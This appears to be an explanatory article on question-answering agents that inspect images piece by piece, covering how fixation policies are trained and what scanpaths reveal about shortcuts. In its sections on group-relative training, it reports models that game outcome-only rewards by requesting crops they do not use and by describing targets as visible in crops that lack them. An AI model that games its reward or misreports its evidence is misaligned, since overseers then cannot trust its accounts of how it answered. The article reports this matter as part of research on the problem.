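# Question-answering agents that look at an image piece by piece, and what their fixations reveal about learned shortcuts

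## What does it mean for an agent to answer a question by looking?

In visual question answering, an AI system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and has to return the answer, usually in a word or two. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the open-ended form of the task and gathered about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images, such as "How many bikes are there?" and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?". Most systems process the whole image at once. Some instead inspect one small region after another, roughly as a person's eyes move over a picture, and answer from what they have gathered.

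These agents leave a record of where they looked, similar to the output of an eye tracker. The record can mislead people about how an agent reached its answer, because the agent may look in the right place and still base its answer on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

### Three fixations

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people blurred photographs and had them sharpen the parts that would help them answer a question. On a photograph of a player with a racket, people sharpened the floor when the question was "What type is the surface?" and the area around the player and the racket when it was "Which game is being played?"

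To answer the question about the surface, an artificial agent might start at the center of the photograph, where it receives a small sharp patch showing the player's shirt and a blurred surround showing a large, even area lower down. It would then move down to a patch with a shoe and a white line, move sideways to a patch of reddish, grainy ground, and answer "clay".

A *glimpse* is the limited view the agent receives at one step, and a *fixation* is the location where it looks then. A *scanpath* is the sequence of fixations on one image, which here runs from shirt to shoe to ground. A *fixation policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next fixation. The agent learns this rule in training, often guided only by whether its final answer was right. A *glimpse agent* is a model that chooses fixations in sequence and answers from its glimpses.

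Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built the agent whose plan most later ones follow. It classified images and took no question, but a question only adds one more input. At step *t* a sensor cuts a glimpse out of the image around the current location. One network turns the glimpse, together with the coordinates of that location, into a list of numbers *g*ₜ. A recurrent network, whose internal state *h* serves as the agent's memory, then merges the new numbers with the old state:

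*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ)

The agent uses its memory, *h*ₜ, to compute its next location and, at the end, its answer. It needs this memory because a single glimpse may not contain enough information to answer the question. On images of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, with glimpses 8 pixels wide, the agent's error rate was 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six. A simple network that received the whole image had an error rate of 1.35%.

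An agent that saw only a small sharp patch would have little information for choosing its next fixation, so many designs add a *peripheral view*, a wider picture of the surroundings at low resolution. Mnih and colleagues cut several squares around the same point, each twice as wide as the last, and shrank the larger ones to the same number of pixels as the smallest. Three squares, the smallest 12 pixels wide, cover an area 48 pixels wide with only 432 values. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) paired each sharp glimpse with one peripheral glimpse four times its size. Their agent outputs an angle and a distance for its next move, which may not take it beyond the peripheral view, and a stop signal once it is ready to answer. They hypothesize that the sharp glimpse mainly supplies detail and the peripheral one mainly helps with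 navigation.

The basic design of these agents has changed little since 2014. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that current agents share with the first one: a module that turns a location into a glimpse, a network that processes the glimpse, a memory, a fixation policy, and a module that produces the output. Designs differ most in the glimpse, the memory and the policy. Some agents imitate the retina by sampling the image along rings that are spaced further apart with distance from the fixation. Others receive rectangular crops, typically starting with the entire image at low resolution, which gives them a coarse view of the whole image before they choose where to look.

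Glimpse agents use *hard attention*, in which a model selects some regions of the image and excludes the rest from further processing. The more common alternative is *soft attention*. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues, 2018) describes a soft-attention model as dividing the image into cells, computing a weight for each cell from its content and the question, and adding up the weighted cells. The weights sum to 1 and in practice never reach 0, so irrelevant background can still affect the output. On a map of these weights, bright areas mark emphasis, but the dark areas also contribute. In a glimpse agent without a peripheral view, pixels outside every glimpse contribute nothing.

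### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when a correlation in that data no longer holds. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which drew together failures that researchers had reported under many names. In one example, an image classifier recognizes cows on grassland but misses a cow on a beach, because it learned to use grass to predict "cow". In another, a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

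Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules by where they fail. Some rules that give the right answers on the training images fail on new images from the same source, because they fit accidents of the training sample. The rules that succeed on both sets include the intended rule and the shortcuts. The shortcuts fail only when the images change in some systematic way.

In one small experiment, a simple network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the training images equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number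 of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

Ordinary testing could not have revealed which of the three the network had learned. Machine learning researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same distribution. Two rules that give the same answer on every image this distribution can produce will get the same score on any such test set, however large. Real correlations are seldom perfect, but the rules can still be hard to tell apart. If the background matches the label in 95 of 100 photographs, a rule that uses only the background scores 95%, and so might a decent cow recognizer that makes occasional mistakes. Separating the rules requires *conflict images*, such as a star at the top left, in which the shortcut and the intended evidence give different answers.

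### Why a scanpath looks like better evidence

Accuracy doesn't show which rule an agent has learned, so researchers look for other evidence, and the scanpath is an appealing source. A glimpse agent must output coordinates to work at all, so researchers can observe its fixations without decoding the inside of a network. The order of the fixations can suggest a procedure, such as finding the player, following the legs down, and then examining the ground. Each fixation also has a definite location in the image, which an observer can compare with the location the question is about.

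Scanpaths also vary with the task, as Alfred Yarbus's eye-movement recordings showed for humans in the 1960s. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one agent on different objectives. The version trained to understand whole scenes predicted human fixations better than the versions trained to search scenes or classify them. Hassler and colleagues found that their agent's typical fixations differed between tasks and datasets but stayed much the same when they retrained it from different random starting points. Fixations therefore carry information about what an agent has learned.

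It is hard to tell how much an agent's fixations reveal about how it answers a question. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that appeared to distinguish subtle shades of color in a maze, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint. They took the same route as an animal that sees color would, and the experimenters found the real cue only when they controlled for odor. People can misread a well-aimed scanpath in the same way, because they find it hard to imagine solving a visual problem differently from how they would solve it themselves.

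### Looking, evidence and dependence

Someone who concludes from a scanpath that an agent "used" a region is making three claims, each of which needs its own support.

- **The agent looked at the region.** One of its fixations fell there. The scanpath settles this.
- **The region held the intended evidence**, meaning the part and property of the image that the question is about. Someone has to judge this from the image and the question.
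- **The answer depended on that evidence.** Had the evidence been different and everything else the same, the answer would have changed accordingly. This is a claim about what would happen on another image, and a single scanpath contains no other image.

To check whether the sharpened regions held the evidence, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people, who answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original images. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient, but this does not show that they were necessary. As Das and colleagues point out, any larger region that includes the cat is also sufficient for naming the animal. Fixations also do not show which properties of a region the agent used. In the tennis example, it could have used the color, texture or position of the patch of ground.

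The stars and moons show how dependence can fail even when the other conditions are met. A glimpse agent trained on those images to answer "Is this a star or a moon?" might fixate the star at the top right, get a clear view of its points, and answer "star". But an agent built like that of Mnih and colleagues also receives the coordinates of each fixation, and in the training images the coordinates alone were enough to determine the answer. If the star is moved to the top left, the agent may fixate it just as accurately and answer "moon". In that case, the shape was clearly visible both times but influenced neither answer.

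People can look directly at a large, visible object and still not report it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. One set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Of 24 radiologists, 20 missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Nobody had asked them about gorillas, so this was not a failure to answer a question.

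An artificial system can take in the evidence it needs and barely use it in its answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five leading vision-language models of the time, systems that process images and text together, to count the legs of animals in pictures altered to show one extra leg. The models averaged 2.12% accuracy, while people who saw the pictures for two seconds scored 93.75%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision component of a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.71%, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The classifier's success shows that the vision component's output contained the information, but not that the rest of the model could have extracted it,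 and none of these models was choosing fixations.

Many current vision-language models can also enlarge parts of an image. Unlike glimpse agents, these *crop-and-zoom agents* start with the whole image. In the setup of *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the model selects a rectangle to enlarge and receives the crop, while the original image stays available throughout. Its answer can therefore depend on parts of the image it never enlarged, whereas a strict glimpse agent can use only the parts along its scanpath.

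Some systems fall in between. FoveateR, the model in *Foveated Reasoning* (2026), starts with a low-resolution version of the whole image and fixates only when it needs more detail. When asked about a bird's wing and eye colors, it made two separate fixations. When the low-resolution image was clear enough, it answered correctly without fixating, so an answer can also depend on evidence that no fixation covered.

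## How does an agent learn where to look?

Most datasets for visual question answering contain images, questions and correct answers, but no instructions about where to look. Agents therefore learn their fixation policies mainly by trial and error. During training, an agent tries fixations and gives an answer, and the training procedure makes the choices that came before correct answers more likely. Researchers trained the first glimpse agents this way and train today's crop-and-zoom agents in much the same way.

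### The Recurrent Attention Model, step by step

Mnih and colleagues named their 2014 agent the Recurrent Attention Model. It handles each glimpse in the same order:

1. The sensor cuts out a glimpse around the current location, a pair of coordinates with (0, 0) at the center of the image and (−1, −1) at the top left corner. The first location is random.
2. The glimpse network turns the pixels into 128 numbers and the coordinates into another 128, then merges both into the 256 numbers of *g*ₜ, with which the recurrent network updates the memory *h*ₜ.
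3. The location network computes a point from *h*ₜ. The agent draws its next location at random from a bell curve centered on that point, so it usually lands nearby and sometimes tries a place further off.
4. After the last glimpse, the action network computes a probability for each possible answer from *h*ₜ.

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the error. Mnih and colleagues used it to train the glimpse network, the recurrent network and the action network on the correct labels. Backpropagation doesn't work for the location network because the agent draws a location at random and cuts out a patch there, which interrupts the calculation. The training data also has no correct location to compare the choice with.

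### Learning from right and wrong answers

Mnih and colleagues trained the location network with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent makes many practice runs, and the rule estimates from them how to change the weights:

∇*J* ≈ (1/*M*) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(*l*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × (*R* − *b*ₜ)

*J* is the average reward the agent can expect, and its gradient ∇*J* is the direction of change in the weights that raises *J* fastest. *M* is the number of practice runs. The sums are over the runs *i* and the steps *t* within each run. The term π(*l*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy assigned to the location the agent chose, *l*ₜ, given everything the agent had received up to then, *s*ₜ. *R* is the reward for the run, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The baseline *b*ₜ is the agent's own prediction of that reward at step *t*, which it learns during the same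 training.

To see what the rule does, suppose the location network outputs a horizontal position of 0.20, the bell curve around it has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the agent draws 0.30. The gradient of a bell curve's log-probability with respect to its center is the distance between the draw and the center, divided by the squared standard deviation, which here is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. Suppose also that the baseline is 0.6, meaning the agent expected to be right 60% of the time.

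If the answer is correct, the update is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. With a step size of 0.005, the center moves by 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.22, toward the place the agent tried. If the answer is wrong, the update is 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6, and the center moves away from that place, to 0.17. Without the baseline, a correct answer would move the center to 0.25 and a wrong one would leave it at 0.20. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates vary less without changing their average. In the real network, the update changes the weights that produced the center, so it also affects other images.

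The patch at 0.30 affects the reward only through the final answer. If the agent guesses correctly after looking at an empty corner, the rule still makes it more likely to choose that corner again. In a run with six glimpses, the same *R* enters the update for every choice of location, whether or not the glimpse helped.

Learning succeeds anyway because the effects of lucky guesses cancel out over many runs. When the agent looks at a useless location, its success rate matches the baseline, so the updates for that location average to zero, while a useful location raises the success rate and the agent becomes more likely to look there. On images 100 pixels wide, where a digit lay among eight fragments of other digits, Mnih and colleagues' agent had an error rate of 10.83% with eight glimpses. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the time, processed the whole image and had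 an error rate of 16.51%. The agent also learned a simple game of catching a falling ball. Although it was rewarded only for catches, it learned to track the ball with its glimpses and caught it about 85% of the time.

A correlation that holds across the whole training set does not cancel out. In the stars and moons example, position predicted the shape in every training image, so a glimpse that showed only where the object was would raise the success rate as much as one that showed its points.

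Later glimpse agents have more refined policies but still learn them by trial and error. Hassler and colleagues' agent computes a probability for every position in the image and draws the next fixation from that map. AdaptiveNN, the system in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), begins with a quick glance at the whole scene. It then uses one network to choose fixations and a second to estimate their value, and the two together determine when to stop looking. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) compares versions of an agent that receive only a sharp patch with versions that also receive a blurred surround. All of them draw each fixation at random from a learned policy.

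### Adding a question

A question has to influence both where the agent looks and what it answers. The usual method is to have a recurrent network read the words one by one and summarize them in a list of numbers, *q*. A glimpse agent can then include *q* whenever it updates its memory:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ, *q*)

The agent computes both its next location and its answer from *h*ₜ, so the question affects both. This also means the agent can learn to answer from the question without using the image. An agent that has learned to answer "yellow" whenever a question mentions bananas can look anywhere and still be right most of the time. Researchers call the tendency of a question's wording to predict its answer a *language prior*.

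Malinowski and colleagues brought hard attention to visual question answering in 2018 and avoided REINFORCE because its updates are noisy. A convolutional network first processes the whole photograph and produces a 10 by 10 grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. The system adds the numbers representing the question to every cell's list. It then measures the overall size (Euclidean length) of each list, keeps the cells with the largest values and discards the rest. A small network answers from the sum of the remaining cells.

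This design does not train the selection directly. Training adjusts the network only through the selected cells, and Malinowski and colleagues assumed that cells useful for the answer would grow in size and unhelpful ones would shrink.

Malinowski and colleagues compared the system with a stacked attention network, a soft-attention design that weights the cells twice, using the first weighted sum to refine the question before the second round. Every step is a smooth calculation, so backpropagation can train the weights directly. They tested on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions, so a language prior learned in training misleads the system. Hard attention with 48 of the 100 cells answered 27.94% of the questions correctly. The two stacked networks they built scored 26.60% and 27.77%, and summing all 100 cells without any attention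 scored 27.96%.

The system could discard half the image with almost no loss of accuracy, but selecting regions did not reduce its reliance on the language prior. The gap between hard and stacked attention was much wider on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. Hard attention scored 89.7%, while earlier work had reported 68.5% and 76.6% for stacked attention.

The selected cells are weaker evidence than a scanpath. The system picks them all at once, so they have no order. The convolutional network also processes the whole photograph first, so a selected cell can carry information from its surroundings. Malinowski and colleagues describe a picture of a tennis court for which one version selected the wrong regions but still answered correctly, which they attribute to chance.

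### Models that crop and zoom

The Recurrent Attention Model and Malinowski and colleagues' system are now mainly of historical interest. Today's leading question-answering systems are large vision-language models, many of which act as agents that crop and zoom in on parts of the image.

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, zoom into and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. The approach scored 95.7% on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. OpenAI also reported that the models sometimes zoomed unnecessarily and could misread even a well-chosen crop. Because OpenAI did not disclose how the approach worked, other groups tried to build open versions.

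Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained one of the first agents that look at an image piece by piece. The model receives the whole image and the question, writes some reasoning, and then either answers or writes the coordinates of a rectangle. If it writes coordinates, an external program crops that part of the image, enlarges it, and appends it to the conversation. The model continues from there and can answer or select another crop.

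Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, express the choice of each crop as a formula:

*T*ᵢ ~ π( · | *I*, *Q*, *T*₁ … *T*ᵢ₋₁, *O*₁ … *O*ᵢ₋₁)

*T*ᵢ is the model's *i*-th request for a crop, *I* is the whole image, *Q* is the question, and *O* is the set of crops received so far. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its request at random from the policy π, as the Recurrent Attention Model draws its locations. The main difference is that this model receives the whole image, which a strict glimpse agent never does.

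Vision-language models don't readily learn to zoom. In early attempts, Zheng and colleagues found that their model seldom zoomed and often chose poor regions when it did. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, describe this as a learning trap. At first the model is bad at zooming, so attempts that zoom fail more often than attempts that rely on text alone, and many training questions don't require a zoom. Training on correct answers then teaches the model to stop zooming before it has become good at it. When Su and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the share of attempts that used a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps.

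The open projects each avoided this problem in a different way. Zheng and colleagues selected training questions that a model could solve with the right crop, and gave a bonus for correct answers that involved a zoom. Su and colleagues first had their model imitate 7,500 worked examples, some containing a deliberate mistake and its correction. They then added what they call a curiosity bonus, which the model receives for zooming on questions where it rarely zooms. The bonus falls to zero once the model zooms often enough.

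Lai, Li and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong built Mini-o3 for longer searches (*Mini-o3*, 2026). It can crop either the original image or an earlier crop. The researchers wrote six demonstrations, had another model imitate them to produce about 6,000 more, and trained Mini-o3 on questions about small objects among many distractors. To save time, they limited it to six turns per question during training. At the start, more than 20% of attempts ran out of turns. The researchers left these attempts out of the updates, because counting them as failures would have taught the model to answer too early. In tests, accuracy kept rising as they raised the limit from 4 turns to 32. On their hardest questions, Mini-o3 scored 48.0%, compared with 35.1% for DeepEyes.

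### Group-relative training

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 all learned with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, 16 in the case of DeepEyes and Mini-o3, and the method compares their rewards. The *advantage* of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

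The group's mean reward serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE. An attempt that scores above the mean has a positive advantage, and training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including its coordinates. An attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities. If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

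The reward itself mostly measures whether the answer was correct. Su and colleagues start from 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and Lai and colleagues have a separate language model judge whether the answer matches the reference. Zheng and colleagues use three terms for a complete attempt τ:

*R*(τ) = *R*_accuracy(τ) + *R*_format(τ) + [answer correct] × *R*_tool(τ)

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second a properly structured response. The third is the bonus, which the model receives only if its answer is correct and it made at least one crop. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming, and its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K, another set of very large images, was 53.4% instead of 75.1%. When the researchers gave the bonus for wrong answers too, the model kept zooming a little but did not zoom more as training went on, and it scored 72.1%.

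### Why a shortcut earns full credit

None of the three terms depends on what a crop showed or on whether the model used it. Suppose the question is "What color is the scarf of the woman at the bus stop?", the correct answer is "red", and most scarves in the training questions are red. The table shows four possible attempts. For simplicity, a correct answer earns 1, the zoom bonus is 0.5, and the format term is left out because it is the same for all four.

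| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarges the scarf, identifies it as red, answers "red" | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Enlarges a parked car, answers "red" because scarves usually are | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Enlarges nothing, answers "red" because scarves usually are | 1.0 | 0 |
| Enlarges the scarf, misjudges its color in the shade, answers "brown" | 0 | −1.63 |

The first two attempts receive the same credit, although only the first used the intended evidence. The second also receives more credit than the third, which took the same shortcut without looking. The fourth looked in the right place and tried to use what was there, but training makes that behavior less likely.

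This is the general problem with an *outcome-only reward*, a training signal that depends on the final answer but not on how the model reached it. DeepEyes's bonus also depends on whether the model zoomed, but not on whether the zoom helped. Some newer training schemes reward the choice of crop as well.

A shortcut can earn as much credit as careful looking on one question but less overall. If scarves are red in 60% of the training questions, a model that always answers "red" will earn less credit on average than one that can identify the color from a crop. The shortcut has the advantage when it works nearly as often as the intended evidence and is easier to learn, or when the model is still bad at reading crops. For example, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time will earn more credit than careful looking that is right 90% of the time.

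Su and colleagues observed a version of this. They trained one variant without the examples of corrected mistakes, so it never learned how to respond when a visual operation failed. Its operations failed more often as training went on, yet it kept requesting them and often answered correctly. It earned the curiosity bonus for the requests and the accuracy reward for answers it had worked out from text.

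Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model at intermediate stages. Its accuracy on V\* without any zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its descriptions of the crops became less accurate. Early on, the model described the target as visible in 51.7% of the crops that did not contain it, and by the end it did so in all of them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happens because fewer training questions require a crop as the model gets better at answering from the whole image, so the reward no longer encourages it to read the crop correctly.

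Results from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, support the same conclusion. They trained two vision-language models to crop and zoom, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks, with and without the tool, at 21 points during training. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training made the tool less likely to cause errors on questions the models could answer without it, but did little to help the models correct mistakes by zooming.

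An experiment by Zheng and colleagues also partly fits this. They trained the same starting model on the same data to reason in text only, and it scored 88.5% on V\*, close to DeepEyes's 90.1%. On HR-Bench 8K, whose images are even larger, the text-only model scored 60.8% and DeepEyes 72.6%, so training with crops helped there. But when Zhao and colleagues compared the finished DeepEyes's accuracy on that benchmark with and without zooming, the difference was only 1.4 points, so practice with crops may have improved the model's reading of the whole image.

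It is not yet certain that the reward causes models to ignore their crops. Wang and colleagues point out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model uses its crops, but they call the link to the failures they observed a hypothesis. Testing it would require training matched models that differ only in their reward. Mini-o3's accuracy falls sharply when random crops replace the ones it selected, while DeepEyes's hardly changes, even though both learned from rewards for correct answers. Such rewards can therefore produce a model that ignores its crops, but they don't always do so. Mini-o3's harder training questions may explain part of the difference, because answering them without a search would have earned less reward.

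### What each agent sees outside its fixation

Whatever its reward, an agent can only use the information it receives, so its scanpath reveals more about what the answer could have depended on when less information comes from outside its fixations. Some early glimpse agents were less restricted than they appear. For images 100 pixels wide, Mnih and colleagues gave their agent four nested squares, the largest 96 pixels across, so a single fixation at the center took in 92% of the image, most of it blurred.

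| Type of agent | What it receives from outside the current fixation | What the answer can depend on besides the sharp regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sharp patch (Mnih and colleagues, simplest version) | Nothing new, only its memory of earlier glimpses | The coordinates of its fixations |
| Nested squares (Mnih and colleagues, larger versions) | A surround that gets blurrier with distance and can cover most of the image | Anything recognizable in the blur |
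| Rings around the fixation (Hassler and colleagues) | The surroundings, at a resolution that falls with distance | Anything recognizable at low resolution |
| Sharp patch with one peripheral view (Madan and colleagues) | A wider, low-resolution view of the neighborhood | Coarse shapes and colors near each fixation |
| Coarse view of the whole image first (*Foveated Reasoning*; *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*) | The whole scene in little detail | The type of scene, its layout and its large objects |
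| Selected grid cells (Malinowski and colleagues) | No other cells, but a network has already processed the whole image | Context that the network mixed into the selected cells |
| Crop-and-zoom (Zheng and colleagues; Su and colleagues; Lai and colleagues) | The whole image and all earlier crops | Anything visible in the whole image, including regions it never enlarged |

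## What can a scanpath say about an agent's strategy?

The scanpath of a strict glimpse agent limits what its answer could have depended on. Researchers often also want to infer from it the agent's *strategy*, the procedure it uses to get from an image and a question to an answer. Psychologists have tried to make similar inferences from people's eye movements, with mixed success.

### One painting, seven tasks

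The best-known evidence that a task changes where people look comes from Alfred Yarbus. His book, published in English in 1967, includes recordings of one person's eye movements while looking at *Unexpected Visitor*, Ilya Repin's painting of a revolutionary who returns home from exile. The person viewed it seven times, for three minutes each time, a day or two apart. One viewing had no particular task. In the others, Yarbus asked the person to judge the family's wealth, estimate the people's ages, guess what they had been doing before the visitor arrived, remember their clothes, remember where the people and objects were, or guess how long the visitor had been away.

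The viewer fixated mostly on faces when asked about ages, and across the room when asked to remember positions. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) recount in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* that these differences between scanpaths were larger than those among seven people who viewed the painting freely. Yarbus concluded that people fixate whatever may carry "essential or useful information".

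Those seven recordings came from a single viewer, who had a device attached to the eye and could hardly move their head. Fačevicová and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 people and a modern eye tracker. They divided the painting into seven regions and measured how long each person looked at each one. Viewing time depended on the task, as Yarbus had described.

### From the gaze back to the task

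Yarbus set the task and observed the gaze. Anyone who infers a strategy from a scanpath has to reason in the opposite direction, which researchers call the *inverse Yarbus problem*. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

P(*A* | *x*) / P(*B* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

*A* and *B* are two candidate tasks or strategies, and *x* is the scanpath. The last fraction gives the odds between the candidates before anyone looks at the scanpath. The fraction before that compares how often each candidate produces such a scanpath, and the scanpath changes the odds only through this comparison. Suppose people fixate mainly on faces 60% of the time when the question is about ages and 20% of the time when it is about positions. A scanpath mainly on faces triples the odds in favor of the age question. If the rate is 60% for both questions, such a scanpath leaves the odds unchanged.

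The same would be true of two agents that tell stars from moons, one by shape and the other by location, since both have to find the object first.

In 2012, Greene and colleagues tried to infer people's tasks from their eye movements and reported that they could not. According to Wermeskerken and colleagues (2017), viewers looked at 64 grayscale photographs for 10 or 60 seconds under four instructions: memorize the picture, judge the decade in which it was taken, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge their wealth. Neither a computer classifier nor human judges, who saw the eye movements drawn over the photographs, could identify the task above chance. The classifier could, however, identify the photograph and the viewer above chance, so the recordings did contain usable information.

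Three other groups then reanalyzed the same recordings. Their results in the table come from *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021), except for Borji and Itti's figure, which comes from their own paper, *Defending Yarbus* (2014). The third group, Kanan and colleagues, published its analysis as *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* (2014). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

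| Analysis of the same recordings | What the classifier used | Tasks identified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greene and colleagues | Number and average duration of fixations, average length of eye movements, share of the image covered, time spent in each region | 25.9% |
| Borji and Itti | Similar summaries, plus the first five fixations and a map of fixation density | 34.12% |
| Kanan and colleagues | Number and duration of fixations, with a different method of comparison | 37.9% |
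| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | Clusters of fixations, in a model of how the eyes move from one cluster to another | 59.64% |

All four analyses used the same eye movements, so Greene and colleagues failed because of the features and classifiers they chose. Averages such as the number of fixations discard most of the information about where and in what order a person looked. A researcher who finds no difference between two agents' scanpaths may likewise have measured the wrong features.

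Borji and Itti also ran a new experiment, in which 21 people viewed 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven tasks. Their classifier identified the task in 24.21% of cases, compared with 14.29% for random guessing. They concluded that the data support Yarbus, and the result is too far above chance to be a coincidence. But the classifier was still wrong about three times in four, so gaze from a single viewing was weak evidence of the task.

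How well a classifier can identify a person's task from their eye movements depends heavily on how much the tasks differ. Cole and colleagues report that Coco and Keller identified the task in 84% of cases, against 33% for chance, when people searched a scene, named the picture or named objects in it. In their own experiment, people searched scenes, memorized them or rated how pleasant they were, and the classifier most often confused memorizing with the other two. They point out that different mental processes can produce indistinguishable eye movements. They also warn that a classifier can succeed for the wrong reason. If one task involves reading text and another viewing scenes, it may identify what was on the screen rather than what the person was trying to do.

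These experiments are easier than inferring an agent's strategy because the experimenters knew which tasks they had assigned. They could train a classifier on labeled examples and have it choose from a short list. *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* notes that most work on the inverse Yarbus problem relies on such knowledge. Nobody has a list of the strategies an agent might learn from rewards for correct answers, and it may have learned one that nobody has thought of.

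The experiments also aimed to recover the task, which in visual question answering is already known from the question. How the agent answers that question is still unknown, so the more relevant comparison is between viewers who answer the same question in different ways.

### Scanpaths behind right and wrong answers

In *Attention in Reasoning* (2021), Shi Chen, Ming Jiang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 20 people who answered 1,422 questions about photographs. Each person read the question, viewed the photograph for three seconds, and then answered. The researchers chose questions that required a search, and the objects related to each question covered at most 4% of the image. On average, people answered 77.64% correctly.

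In *Predicting Human Scanpaths in Visual Question Answering* (2021), Xianyu Chen, Jiang and Zhao of the same laboratory compared the scanpaths behind correct and incorrect answers in these recordings. People made about the same number of fixations in both cases, averaging 10.12 for correct answers and 10.27 for incorrect ones. But 26.43% of the fixations behind correct answers fell on objects mentioned in the question or answer, compared with 21.60% for incorrect answers. Scanpaths behind incorrect answers were also less similar to one another, perhaps because people can go wrong in many ways.

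These averages amount to 2.7 fixations on relevant objects for a correct answer and 2.2 for an incorrect one. This half-fixation difference is visible over many trials but is far too small to show whether a particular answer was right.

Counting fixations on relevant objects also gives each object equal weight at every moment. Shi Chen and colleagues' AiR framework ("attention with reasoning capability") instead divides each question into steps. The question "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" has three: find the jeans, find the girl wearing them, and find the bag to her left. Each step has its own relevant objects, which the researchers look up in a list of the objects in the photograph.

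They then score how well a map of attention *A* matches the objects for each step. For people, this map shows where their fixations fell. The score for an object inside box *B* is

AiR-E(*B*) = average over the pixels *x* in *B* of (*A*(*x*) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average value of the whole map and σ is its standard deviation. A score of 0 means that the box received no more attention than an average part of the image, and a score of 2 means that it received two standard deviations more. If a step requires only one object, the best match counts. If it involves several groups of objects, as a comparison does, the score is the average across the groups.

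One question was "Is the car different in color than the lamp?" The two objects scored 5.9 and 5.3 for people who answered correctly, so the comparison step scored 5.6. That step scored only 1.9 for people who answered incorrectly, because their fixations largely missed the car. Scores were higher for correct answers on every type of step. The gap was widest for steps that require identifying a property of an object, such as its color, which scored 4.17 for correct answers and 2.03 for incorrect ones.

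Looking at the relevant objects is only weakly correlated with answering correctly. Across questions, the correlation between the attention score and the share of people who answered correctly was highest for comparisons, at 0.329, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. It was only 0.051 for steps that filter objects by some property.

Shi Chen and colleagues also scored neural networks that used soft attention, in which accurate attention did not ensure a correct answer. A network that weighted whole objects got its highest attention score of any step, 3.24, when asked for a property of an object. Its answers were also worst on that step, where it gave the correct answer an average score of only 0.287. The researchers suggest that the networks found the object but were poor at recognizing its properties. Questions about properties also have many possible answers, so they are harder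 to guess than yes-or-no questions.

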